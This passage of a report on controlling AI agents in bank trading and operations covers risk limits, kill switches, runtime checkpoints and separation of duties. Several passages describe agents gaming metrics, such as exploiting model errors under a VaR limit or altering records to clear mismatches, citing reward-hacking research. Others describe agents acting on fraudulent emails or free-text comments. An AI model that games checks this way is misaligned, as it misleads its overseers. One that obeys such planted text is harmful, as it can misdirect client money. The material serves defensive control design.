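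Halving the measured risk has the same effect as doubling the limit. Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of US$100 million and a portfolio with a VaR of US$120 million. It has broken the limit and should reduce its positions. If a new model puts the VaR of the same portfolio at US$60 million, the desk is within the limit and can make the portfolio two-thirds larger. The limit is still US$100 million, so a report that shows only the limit would not show the change. The power to set a limit therefore has to include the power to choose how to measure risk against it.

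The bank handled other limits badly too. By February, the office was at about 270 per cent of one group of limits. Insider Monkey reports that Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to an increase, said she had no memory of the limit and called it "old and outdated". An end-of-day email on 17 April listed a breach of 1,074 per cent that had lasted 71 days. The office also had no limits requiring basic diversification.

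The checks found the breaches. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted by Common Dreams (2013), managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of them, but the reports did not lead to an in-depth review. Setting limits failed because people with an interest in the trades influenced both the limits and the model. Granting exceptions failed too. When a desk stays over a limit for 71 days, it has in effect received an exception, even if nobody has decided how large the excess may become or when it must end. Nobody with the power to stop the traders used it in time.

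The risk managers' independence did not protect the bank either. Under another model, losses could reach US$6.3 billion, close to the eventual figure, but a key risk manager in the office dismissed the number as "garbage".

Replacing the risk manager with an agent would protect a bank from pressure only if the desk had no influence over the people who maintain the agent. An agent would not have forgotten the limit, and it could have refused every increase. But according to Treasury & Risk (2013), the Senate investigators also found that staff had targeted the risk models, and traders pushed for a new model instead of changing their trades. If an agent had made the decisions, the traders would have had the same reason to ask for a change to its instructions or data.

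The desk's agent could have a similar effect without any access to the risk model. If it tries thousands of portfolios and picks the most profitable one within a VaR limit, it will tend to pick one whose risk the model underestimates. The risk function can guard against this by also limiting a simpler measure that does not depend on a model, such as the total face value of the desk's positions.

The risk function also needs its own prices, because a limit on losses is of little use if the desk or its agent can choose the prices that determine the loss. The Hill reports that a JPMorgan spreadsheet from March 2012 put the office's losses for the year at US$161 million under its new valuation methods. Under the earlier methods, they would have been US$593 million.

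### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

JPMorgan had months to act on its breaches, but Knight Capital, a US broker, had minutes. On 1 August 2012 its systems sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm lost more than US$460 million (*Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors*, 2015), or about US$10 million a minute.

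The fault was in a router, a program that divided large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to the market. According to Feldman's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy Knight's new router code to one server, and no other technician checked. The old code on that server had once counted completed child orders and stopped when they added up to the parent order, but Knight had since moved that counting feature and never retested the old code.

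Some orders eligible for a new New York Stock Exchange programme then triggered the defect, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Given an order to buy 1,000 shares in lots of 100, a router with this defect would keep buying after the tenth purchase, when it should stop.

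Knight ignored error messages before the orders went out, according to MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013). The firm paid US$12 million to settle charges that it had violated the market access rule. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to prevent millions of erroneous orders and had not adequately reviewed how well its controls worked.

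The failures at Knight were in checking orders and stopping them. A separate control should have compared the router's running total with the parent orders and blocked the excess. The parent orders already contained the right number of shares, so the firm did not need a more sophisticated limit, and nobody had granted an exception. Once the orders had started, Knight took 45 minutes to stop them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* discusses a control that halts a system when that system behaves abnormally.

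Human approval of each order could not have replaced these controls, because four million orders in 45 minutes is nearly 1,500 a second. A person could, however, have acted on the error messages before trading started or stopped the system once it had started.

### How much an agent can trade before a halt

A risk manager can estimate in advance how much an agent could trade before somebody stops it:

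exposure before a halt = orders per minute × order size × minutes to stop.

If an agent sends 20 orders of EUR 100,000 a minute and the firm needs five minutes to stop it, the exposure is

20 × EUR 100,000 × 5 = EUR 10 million.

The agent could build up a position of at most EUR 10 million, if every order filled and all were in the same direction. The loss on that position would depend on how far the price moved. If it moved 1 per cent against the firm, the firm would lose EUR 100,000, plus the cost of closing the position. If the agent alternately bought and sold, its position would stay smaller, but the firm would still pay trading costs on the whole EUR 10 million.

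The time to stop an agent includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do. Suppose they need three minutes to notice an alert, 90 seconds to decide and 30 seconds to use the kill switch. Making the kill switch instant would reduce the exposure only from EUR 10 million to EUR 9 million. If software halted the agent automatically after five seconds, the exposure would be about EUR 167,000.

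The risk function can also use the formula to set the agent's permitted order rate. If it will accept at most EUR 2 million of unintended trades and people need five minutes to stop the agent, the agent may send only four orders of EUR 100,000 a minute. A firm with several agents should add their exposures together if one fault could affect them all. Ten agents that run on the same model and each send 20 orders of that size a minute could trade EUR 100 million in five minutes.

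A halt can also do harm, so the risk function has to decide how much evidence its software needs before stopping an agent. In the earlier example, a halt partway through the hedge left 84 futures unsold and cost the bank EUR 4,200 for each basis point that yields rose. If yields rose by two basis points before somebody restarted the agent, an unnecessary halt would cost EUR 8,400. If letting a faulty agent continue would cost EUR 100,000, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is greater than

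8,400 ÷ (8,400 + 100,000) ≈ 8 per cent.

Software can stop an agent on fairly weak evidence, but a person should find out what happened before the agent restarts, because a faulty agent could otherwise resume trading. EU rules already require a designated member of staff to restart a strategy that a throttle has stopped.

### A checkpoint between the proposal and the trade

Banks usually assess a model before they use it, but an agent can pass that assessment and still take a wrong step later. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, argue that many serious agent failures are failures of process, such as a skipped approval or an unsafe use of a tool, which emerge only while the agent is working. A firm therefore also needs to check individual actions at runtime, when the agent tries to carry them out.

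MAS, the Singapore regulator, worked with financial institutions and technology companies on a design for such checks, which they proposed in a white paper on 3 July 2026. They call it Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. It covers agents that act on their own, including those that submit trading orders, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts, which work in this order:

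1. The firm writes the agent's mandate and its other rules in a form that software can apply. It stores them in a controls repository, along with the relevant regulatory requirements and product rules.
2. Before each action, the agent's proposal goes into a structured record called the governance envelope. This contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for it.
3. Software checks the agent's identity against a register. If the agent is not on the register, the proposal goes no further.
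4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny it, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe".
5. The system records the proposal, the rules it applied and the outcome in an audit log. Nobody can edit or delete earlier entries without leaving evidence.

Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper* compares the checkpoint to approval by a second person, except that the firm has written the approver's reasoning as code. It also describes a mandate that makes actions outside it unavailable to the agent, not just prohibited. A bank could do this by giving its hedging agent access to the futures exchange but no login for the platform where dealers trade corporate bonds.

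Suppose an agent on the credit desk could propose purchases of the issuer's bonds. With EUR 72 million already on the desk's books, a bank might set the outcomes like this:

| Proposed purchase | Resulting position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 10 million | EUR 82 million | Execute automatically |
| EUR 17 million | EUR 89 million | Execute, but flag it because it is close to the soft limit |
| EUR 25 million | EUR 97 million | Escalate to a risk manager |
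| EUR 30 million | EUR 102 million | Deny |

The risk function still has to set these limits, because SAFR does not set them. The checkpoint can also miss problems that the firm has not written a rule for, such as a purchase that is below every limit but larger than the client asked for.

Checking actions one at a time has the same weakness as checking single slices of an order. Three proposals to buy EUR 10 million each would take the desk from EUR 72 million to EUR 102 million, so each check has to use an up-to-date total. That total has to include bids that clients have not yet accepted. If a trader bids for EUR 25 million while an agent bids for EUR 5 million, both checks may start from EUR 72 million and pass, but the position reaches EUR 102 million if both clients accept. The system can avoid this by reserving part of the limit whenever a bid goes out and releasing it when the bid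 expires.

A firm can build SAFR into its agents, so that they produce the record before each action, or place a gateway between existing agents and the systems they use. A gateway suits a trading desk better because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But it stops only orders that pass through it, so the agent must have no other route to the market. In either design, the risk function should take quantities and positions from the bank's records and treat the agent's explanation as background.

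Escalation leads back to a human reviewer, with all the problems described earlier, and the log cannot show how carefully she considered each trade.

There is little public evidence about how well SAFR works on a trading desk. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that firms have applied it to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client engagement. There, agents pay bills, review documents and draft material for clients. These uses can show that the checkpoint is practical, but not that it is fast or accurate enough for a market where prices change every second.

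SAFR is also voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum still advises firms in Singapore to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier frameworks that MAS developed with the industry were voluntary at first and later shaped its supervision. This is a law firm's prediction, but the record of decisions would be useful even if inspectors didn't ask for it.

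### Can one agent check another?

A firm could go further and have a second agent judge the first one's trades. In *AGENTICAITA*, Letteri (2026) tested a system in which an Analyst agent proposed trades in cryptocurrency derivatives, a Risk Manager agent approved or rejected them, and an Executor agent carried them out. The system ran on live prices for five days in April 2026 but placed no real orders.

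The Analyst looked at the market 157 times and chose not to trade 13 times. The Risk Manager rejected five of the 144 proposals it received, or about 3.5 per cent. Letteri treats these rejections as evidence that the safety controls worked. He also counts them, together with the Analyst's 13 decisions not to trade, as a sign of genuine negotiation between the agents.

The Risk Manager was really two checks. Before using a language model, fixed rules rejected any proposal that

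- was not a clear instruction to buy or sell;
- had a confidence score below 0.60;
- placed its stop-loss, the price at which the system would close a losing position, more than 2 per cent from the entry price;
- was larger than US$500.

All five rejections came from these rules. The language model then reviewed the other 139 proposals. It could change the size of a trade but did not reject any, and the Executor carried out all 139.

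The rejection rate doesn't measure the Risk Manager's accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the 144 proposals were bad. If five were bad, it might have caught all of them or none. If 20 were bad, it caught at most a quarter. A higher rejection rate wouldn't prove that it was better either, since it could reject half of all proposals at random. To measure accuracy, a firm needs proposals for which it already knows the right answer.

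Of the 139 simulated trades, 67 lost money, but this does not show how many were unwise, because a sensible trade can lose and a reckless one can profit. A limit check is easier to test because the correct answer depends only on the rule and the position. A broader judgement, such as whether a trade is wise, takes much longer to test.

The fixed rules were also weaker than they look, because the Analyst supplied most of the numbers they checked. It stated its own confidence, stop-loss and trade size. If it was overconfident, its proposal passed the confidence rule more easily. The Risk Manager then had instructions to base the trade's size on that same confidence score. A human risk manager would have much the same problem if she set each trader's limit by how sure the trader sounded.

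All three agents ran on the same language model, Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters. The Analyst proposed a bet on rising prices in 90 per cent of cases, although Bitcoin fell by about 15 per cent over the period. Letteri attributes this to a bias in how language models reason about finance, which may be partly specific to this model. A checker with the same bias would not flag the proposals. The trial does not prove that this happened, since each approval might have been justified on its own. But a human risk manager would probably have asked why nearly every trade was a bet on rising prices.

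Shared errors can make a second agent much less useful than it appears. The share of proposals that are wrong and still get through is

the trading agent's error rate × the share of those errors that the checker misses.

Suppose the trading agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and gets 2 per cent of them, or 40, wrong. Suppose also that the checker misses 20 per cent of ordinary errors. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, eight wrong proposals get through. If the checker makes the same mistake as the trading agent in half of the 40 cases, it misses all 20 of those and four of the other 20, so 24 get through.

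If a firm tests the checking agent by planting errors that an employee invented among the trading agent's proposals, the checker may catch 80 per cent of them and still miss most of the mistakes that the trading agent really makes. The test should include errors that the trading agent has made before. Using a different model for the checker may help, but not if both agents read the same wrong duration from the same file.

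Letteri plans to add a "Skeptic" agent that would argue against each proposal. The Skeptic could reduce the bias if it has different information or looks for a different kind of problem. If it runs on the same model and sees the same data, it may produce only weak objections that the other agents dismiss.

Ordinary software checks limits on size and price better than a language model because it gives the same answer every time. An agent can add more by looking for problems that the rules do not cover. In the bond trade, it might read the issuer's accounts and find that the desk also owns EUR 40 million of bonds from the issuer's parent company. The desk's exposure to the group after the purchase would be EUR 137 million, but the issuer limit covers only EUR 97 million of it. The agent should send that finding to the risk manager, who would lose only a few minutes if it were wrong.

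### When someone switches off the control

A check protects a firm only while the check is running. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report on four trading agents that their own company, Hygentra, ran from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 18 per cent of them with real orders and the rest in simulation.

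Each agent chose what to trade and declared a stop-loss. A separate trading engine was supposed to close the position if its loss reached that limit. This generally worked. The stop-losses contained 97.5 per cent of the agents' gross losses, and the agents did not take more risk after losing.

But from 13 to 25 August, a configuration flag stopped the engine from executing stop-losses or closing positions that had reached their profit targets. Hygentra had changed the setting intentionally while moving its infrastructure, and the agents had neither requested nor made the change. During those 13 days, other processes, including jobs that reconcile the company's records with the trading venue's, closed 30 positions.

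Bitcoin rose by more than 7 per cent on two separate days in that period. An agent that had bet on a fall could have lost far more than its declared stop-loss on either day. The outage made two agents' results look better. Without the 30 trades, one agent's summed returns fall from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points, and another's from 9.9 to -4.7. A firm that judged its controls by profit might therefore conclude that it was better off without them.

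The agents could not override the stop-loss, but anyone who could change the configuration could switch it off. Switching off a control amounts to granting an exception for every trade it would have stopped, so the decision belongs to the risk function even when the reason is technical. An engineer who needs to switch off the stop-losses should have to ask a risk manager, who can first close the open positions or stop the agents from trading. The permission should also have an end time, so that the control comes back on automatically.

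The risk function should test its controls rather than assume they work because they appear in the design. Software can send a test order that the control ought to block, with a second block to keep the order out of the market. If the order gets past the first control, the software should stop the agent. The system should also block trades whenever the control itself is unavailable. This would sometimes interrupt trading unnecessarily, but otherwise a server failure could let an agent trade without limits.

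Hygentra's other exception lasted longer. Each agent was supposed to hold at most five positions at once, but one reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days. It later became the most profitable of the four agents. A hard limit would have blocked the sixth position. If the company wanted to let its best agent hold more, someone should have raised the limit openly and stated the reason.

Hygentra wants to sell trading agents, and its paper covers only four. Its account of its own failures is therefore more persuasive than its general claim that the controls worked.

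### Should the desk hold EUR 97 million?

In the bond trade, a risk manager has to decide whether to let the desk exceed its soft limit while the pension fund waits for a price. She has to judge whether the bank should own so much of one company's debt, and the trader decides whether 99.40 is a good bid.

The futures hedge does not remove that risk. If the issuer's credit weakens and the yield on its bonds rises by half a percentage point more than government yields, the new purchase loses

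EUR 24.85 million × 4.5 × 0.005 ≈ EUR 559,000.

If the company defaults and the bank recovers 40 per cent of the face value, the purchase adds about EUR 15 million to the loss. The trader hopes to earn EUR 50,000 by reselling the bond.

An agent working for the risk function can prepare these figures in seconds. It should take the EUR 72 million position from the bank's official records, not from the desk's agent. It can also look for other exposures to the same company, unsettled purchases and bids that other clients might accept. The trader should say how quickly he expects to resell the bond and why, since he may know of a buyer.

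The risk manager has options between approving the full EUR 25 million and refusing it. She could let the desk buy EUR 18 million, which would take it exactly to the soft limit, although the pension fund may not want to split the sale. Or she could accept a position of EUR 97 million on condition that the desk sells EUR 7 million by Friday. The second option suits a trader who has a likely buyer. If he has none, the deadline could force him to sell at a poor price, and she would do better to approve less or refuse.

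A risk agent could make this decision too, and would probably reach the same answer in an ordinary case. Suppose risk managers have accepted 98 of the last 100 such requests. The soft limit may be too low, or the managers may have stopped thinking about the requests. Neither is a reason to let an agent grant exceptions. If the same conditions always lead to approval, the risk function can turn them into a rule, for example that the desk may hold up to EUR 95 million of an issuer's bonds for two days after buying from a client. Software can then apply a rule that people set when no client was waiting. The EUR 97 million request would still go to the risk manager because it falls outside the rule.

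If she accepts, her approval should cover this purchase only and state the maximum position, the deadline and her reason. The system can then enforce the terms. If the desk still owns EUR 97 million of the bonds after Friday, the system should stop it from buying more and alert the risk manager and the head of the desk. It should not sell the bonds automatically, because a forced sale could cost more than waiting another day. She can extend the deadline, but only through a new approval in her name.

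## Which decisions should operations keep?

Operations should keep the decisions to change an official record, to change where money goes, and to send money that the recipient might not return. AI agents can do most of the matching and investigating that come before those decisions. Order size matters less in operations than on the trading desk, because one edit to a client's account number can misdirect every later payment to that client.

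### Which mistakes can a firm undo?

The steps after a trade differ in how much harm a mistake does and how long it stays hidden. The table shows what is usual for a bank.

| Step | Can the bank undo a mistake? | When does someone notice? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the trade | Yes, by cancelling the entry and making a new one | Usually the same day, when the client's terms arrive | The bank, if it has hedged the wrong position |
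| Confirming the terms | Yes, before settlement, if the client agrees | The same day or the next | Whichever side had the terms wrong |
| Reconciling records | Yes, but a false match can hide another mistake | Sometimes months later | The bank |
| Exchanging collateral | Usually, unless the other party has failed | At the next day's calculation | The party that gave too much or collected too little |
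| Sending settlement instructions | Yes, before settlement, though both sides may have to cancel | When the two sides' instructions don't match | The party that causes the delay |
| Releasing a payment | Only if the recipient agrees or a court orders it | Within hours or a day | The payer, until it recovers the money |
| Reporting to regulators | Yes, by sending a corrected report | Sometimes months later | The bank, through fines |

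Cancelling a wrong entry does not undo its effects. If someone books the bond purchase as EUR 2.5 million instead of EUR 25 million, the desk's hedging agent will sell about 22 futures instead of 224. If yields then rise by five basis points before anyone corrects the entry, the bank loses about EUR 50,000.

The futures hedge requires collateral, which is cash or securities that one party hands over to secure what it owes. If yields fall by ten basis points, the bank loses EUR 112,000 on its 224 contracts and must pay that amount to the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of futures. The bond gains about the same amount, but the bank has not received that gain in cash. An agent can check the clearing house's demand with one multiplication. The bank would probably recover an overpayment to the clearing house the next day, but it might not recover one made to a hedge fund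 that was about to collapse.

### What failed settlements cost

A securities trade settles only after both sides have sent matching instructions. In Europe, many trades settle on TARGET2-Securities (T2S), a platform that the euro area's central banks run. When a trade settles late, the party responsible pays a penalty.

Those penalties averaged EUR 142 million a month in 2022, according to PostTrade 360's *Settlement efficiency still not good enough finds ECB report*, and more than EUR 52 million in 2024, according to the AFM. In 2025 the average fell by 18.3 per cent to EUR 43.1 million, although penalties reached EUR 98.7 million in May, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. The average fell even though the platform settled a record 922,533 transactions a day in 2025, 16.1 per cent more than in 2024, according to the ECB. These figures do not show whether AI contributed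 to the fall.

Between 97.3 and 98.6 per cent of trades by value settled on time each month from January to September 2025, according to the ECB's *Statistics of payment instructions processed by T2S*. The average penalty in 2025 was EUR 38.60. A typical mistake in a settlement instruction therefore costs little, and someone notices it quickly, which makes this work suitable for agents.

### Investigating, proposing and posting

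Suppose the bank's books show EUR 25 million of the bond and its custodian's statement shows EUR 2.5 million. Somebody has to find out why, propose which record to change, and post the correction (enter it in the official record). A firm should grant the authority for each step separately.

An agent needs only read access to investigate. It can search the trade record, the client's messages and the custodian's statement, and if it reaches the wrong conclusion, it wastes some time. An agent that proposes a correction also influences the person who decides, but it doesn't change the records.

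Posting a correction removes the mismatch from the list of open cases even if the correction is wrong. If an agent changes the bank's books to EUR 2.5 million, the two records match and nobody has a reason to look again, although the bank may be missing EUR 22.5 million of bonds. An agent judged by how many mismatches it clears can therefore score well by altering whichever record is easier to change. The AFM describes an Anthropic study in which a model rewarded for completing programming tasks learned to end programs early so that tests appeared to succeed. The study did not involve reconciliation, but an agent with posting rights would have a similar shortcut.

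A firm can let an agent post trivial corrections, such as rounding differences below EUR 5, if separate software checks each one against a record that the agent cannot edit. The firm also needs to limit the daily total, because 10,000 corrections of just under EUR 5 come to almost EUR 50,000.

Messages to clients and counterparties need similar care. An agent that asks a client for a missing document is still investigating, but if it writes that the bank accepts a different settlement date, it may have changed the terms of the trade.

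### Why bank details need more protection

A wrongly matched trade affects one transaction, and the counterparty will probably complain. But a wrong account number affects every later payment, and each one looks correct because it agrees with the bank's own record. Criminals also have a reason to cause this mistake. They can send an email that appears to come from a client, and an agent that reads the inbox may act on it.

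Suppose the bank owes a client EUR 2 million in cash collateral, and a message asks it to pay into a new account. Someone can telephone the client to check, using a number the bank already had, but this may delay the payment by a day. If the delay costs interest at 3 per cent a year, the bank loses

EUR 2 million × 0.03 ÷ 360 ≈ EUR 167.

If the request is fraudulent and the bank never recovers the money, it loses EUR 2 million. The call is worth making if more than one request in 12,000 is fraudulent.

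An agent can compare the request with the client's earlier messages and tell staff if it looks unusual. The agent should not have permission to change the account. One employee should call the client and enter the new details, and another should approve them.

Trades that settle by delivery versus payment already have some protection against theft, because the cash moves only if the securities do. Collateral, fees and interest payments often lack this protection, so a firm should be stricter about them even when the amounts are smaller.

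### What agents do in post-trade work

Most published figures on agents in post-trade work come from the companies that sell the agents, and they measure time rather than accuracy. Smartstream, which sells reconciliation software, announced in June 2026 that its agents had cut the time to investigate an exception from 14 minutes to 30 seconds in pilots at large institutions. Its clients expect to automate 50 to 70 per cent of the work in the first year. The agents can write to counterparties on their own, but firms can choose which steps need approval. Smartstream gives no figure for how often the agents reach the wrong conclusion.

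Agents save enough time for employees to review their results carefully. A team with 500 exceptions a day would need about 117 hours to investigate them at 14 minutes each. If agents investigated them and employees spent two minutes checking each result, the team would need about 17 hours.

The firm has more reason to worry about the rare expensive case than about the agent's average error rate. At EUR 60 an hour, 14 minutes of an employee's time costs EUR 14. The average T2S penalty is EUR 38.60, so counting only penalties and the employee's time, replacing the employee would save money even if the agent caused one extra penalty in every three cases. Few banks would accept that many, because a late delivery also annoys the client, who may then be unable to deliver the same bond to someone else.

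Duco, another supplier, launched agents in May 2026 that set up new reconciliations. The Paypers' *Duco launches agentic operations platform for finance* reports that ten firms were using them in live work. Duco says setting up a reconciliation now takes four hours instead of two days, with the agents working for about 20 minutes and people spending the rest reviewing the results. The agents use Duco's existing matching rules, so the same two records should produce the same match every time. Reviewing the setup carefully makes sense because one wrong rule could produce thousands of false matches.

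Datos Insights' *Agentic AI in Capital Markets* describes a similar pattern, in which people review the work at defined checkpoints rather than after every transaction. There is no consensus on where the checkpoints should go. Global Custodian's *Can AI fix settlement fails?* reports that post-trade experts at an industry event in November 2026 disagreed about which parts of handling failed settlements suit agents.

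Regulatory reports are harder to check than matches because nobody may read a particular report for months. The AFM warns that when data is missing or inconsistent, a language model may fill the gap with something plausible. For example, if the record doesn't identify who made the investment decision, the model might name the trader when an algorithm had decided. The AFM says firms should not treat a model's output as evidence unless they can trace it to source data and a person has reviewed it. So an agent should copy each field from a named record and refer any gap to an employee. A person should also approve the rules that turn trades into reports, since a mistake in a rule would affect every report that uses it.

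### Less time to check

Next-day settlement gives operations less time to catch mistakes. The United States adopted it in May 2024, and the EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to follow on 11 October 2027. Until then, most European securities trades settle after two working days.

The time for checking falls by much more than half. Suppose the pension fund sells its bond at 15:00 on Monday, operations staff work from 08:00 to 18:00, and they must resolve any mismatch by the evening before settlement. They have 13 hours if the trade settles on Wednesday (three on Monday and ten on Tuesday), but only three if it settles on Tuesday.

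Agents are useful here because they can investigate a mismatch within minutes of the trade. According to the AFM, the securities depositories' AI tools mentioned earlier can also warn firms of likely penalties in time to avoid them. But a shorter deadline encourages employees to approve whatever the agent proposes at 17:55. A firm should tell employees in advance that they may let a trade settle late, because a day's delay usually costs far less than a payment to the wrong account.

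### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent more than US$900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, although three people had approved the transaction. The fullest account here is the federal appeals court judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (Second Circuit, 2022).

Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about US$894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank so that only the interest left the bank.

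Citibank required three people to review the transaction. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it, and an "approver", a senior manager in Delaware, gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, but he filled in only one, which all three men believed was enough.

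Citibank had meant to send US$7.8 million in interest, according to Banking Dive. It discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some asset managers returned about US$385 million, but ten refused. The loan was not due for another three years, and people in the market thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, so its loans were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value. A lender with US$10 million of the loan could have sold it for US$2 million to US$3 million, but had instead received the full US$10 million from Citibank.

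In February 2021, the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the lenders could keep the money under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are repaid by mistake. The Second Circuit set that ruling aside on 8 September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reported that the lenders still holding part of the remaining US$504 million agreed to return it, and that the case ended that December.

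Citibank therefore won, but it went without US$504 million for the 25 months until the appeal. At an assumed interest rate of 2 per cent, that would have cost it about US$21 million, before any legal fees.

Citibank's three approvals failed because all three men misunderstood the Flexcube software in the same way, even though they worked for two employers on two continents. A more careful look would therefore not have helped.

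A better check would have used information from outside the transaction screen. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest. Software that compared that amount with the total about to leave the bank would have found that the payment was more than 100 times too large, without knowing which fields on the screen mattered. An AI agent acting as a fourth reviewer might not have helped if it had learned the same wrong procedure from staff, or had read only the maker's note that the principal was going to the wash account.

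Judge Furman contrasted Citibank's strict checks on wire transfers with its lack of rigorous controls on the payment notices it sent to lenders, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021). The firm advises banks to draft notices clearly, because a discrepancy between the notice and the payment can help a bank argue that the recipient should have recognised the mistake. If an agent writes these notices, separate software should compare each one with the payment before either goes out.

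### Can one agent work for both the desk and operations?

One agent should not work for both the desk and operations on the same trade, although sharing one would save work and time. It would already have the terms the trader agreed, so nobody would have to retype them. It could also start on the confirmation immediately, which matters when trades settle the next day.

But a confirmation is useful only if it can show that the desk's record is wrong. An agent that misreads the client's message and then checks the booking against its own notes will find no mismatch. A trader who wanted to hide a loss could also tell the agent to ignore a client's message that would reveal it. As described earlier, the rules on algorithmic trading do not prevent a firm from combining the roles, so the firm has to separate them itself.

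Giving the agents two names is not enough. They need different credentials, records and owners, and the firm can test each of these.

| | What to separate | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The desk's agent can submit a trade but cannot edit confirmations, bank details or payments | Try to release a dummy payment with the desk agent's login |
| Records | The operations agent reads the client's confirmation and the custodian's statement directly | Plant a wrong amount in the desk's record and see whether the agent reports it |
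| Owners | Someone in operations controls the agent's instructions, stored notes and updates | Have a trader try to change the instructions |

The agents can run on the same language model, because having separate records matters more than having separate models. The same is true when one agent checks another for the risk function.

The desk's agent should pass trade details through the booking system in fixed fields, such as price and quantity. If it can also send free text, the operations agent might treat a comment like "client has already confirmed" as an instruction. A technician who can edit both agents is also a risk, so someone else should approve changes to either one.

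A small firm may not have enough people to give each agent a different owner. It can still compare its books with records from an outside custodian or fund administrator, as long as nobody at the firm can edit those records. It should also deny the trading agent access to payments.

### Confirming and settling the bond

In the running example, the bank owes the pension fund EUR 24.85 million plus accrued interest. Suppose the bond pays 4 per cent a year and 90 days' interest has built up since the last payment. The interest is

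EUR 25 million × 0.04 × 90 ÷ 360 = EUR 250,000,

so the bank should pay EUR 25.1 million in total.

The amount on the fund's confirmation is EUR 2,778 lower than in the bank's record. The operations agent recognises the difference as one day's interest and finds that the fund expects to settle on Tuesday and the bank on Wednesday. It proposes changing the bank's date. An operations employee then reads the original messages and asks the trader what he agreed. The trader can answer, but he can't edit the record. If the fund is right, the employee posts the change. If the bank is right, she asks the fund to correct its confirmation.

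Once the terms agree, the agent can send the settlement instruction without approval, because it only has to copy the confirmed details and the depository will compare them with the fund's. It can also take over preparing the payment from an employee, but another employee should still approve it. The approval screen should show the total that will leave the bank, and the amount and account from the fund's confirmation rather than from the agent's summary. Under delivery versus payment, the bank pays the EUR 25.1 million only if it receives the bond.

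After settlement, the agent can compare the custodian's statement with the bank's books and report any difference. It can also fill in the regulatory report from the confirmed record, leaving any missing fields for an employee to complete.

If the two sides still disagree about the date on Monday evening, the employee has to choose between guessing and letting the trade settle late. At an assumed penalty of 0.2 basis points a day, a late settlement would cost about EUR 500. She should let it settle late and ask the fund again in the morning.

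## When should an agent be given more authority, and when should it lose it?

A firm should give an agent more authority in small steps, each based on evidence from the step before. It should take authority back when that evidence no longer applies to the agent or the market. Someone outside the desk should make both decisions. No practical trial is long enough to rule out rare, very expensive errors, so the firm also has to cap how much the agent could lose.

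### Five stages for the hedging agent

Suppose the agent that hedges the credit desk's bonds has about ten hedges a day to make, most of them only a few futures contracts. The bank could extend its authority like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the bank learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical tests | Works out hedges for past bond trades | Wrong calculations, broken rules, behaviour in past crises | How the agent copes with live data |
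| Shadow mode | Works out hedges on live data, but traders place their own | How often the agent is wrong today | What its orders would cost |
| Proposals with approval | Proposes each hedge to a trader | What traders change, and why | How it performs without a reviewer |
| Small hard limits | Sells up to 50 contracts a day alone | Real prices, delays and rejected orders | How larger orders would fare |
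| Wider limits | Sells up to 250 contracts a day alone | Performance over months of ordinary trading | How often rare errors occur |

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to test how their algorithms behave in a system separate from the one that trades. The choice of past data also matters, and some firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) deliberately tested on periods of market stress and quickly added new ones as they occurred.

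OpenAI has measured how well a similar replay predicts a model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their predicted rates were generally within two to five times the real ones. But one kind, which they call calculator hacking, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. A bank should therefore copy the agent's live tools and data feeds as closely as it can, and treat an error rate from historical tests as a rough guide.

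Shadow mode avoids the problem of memorised outcomes. In sixty trading days, it would give the bank about 600 hedges to compare with the correct numbers of contracts. During the approval stage, separate software should keep checking the number of contracts in each proposal, because a count of the proposals traders refuse would leave out the errors they miss.

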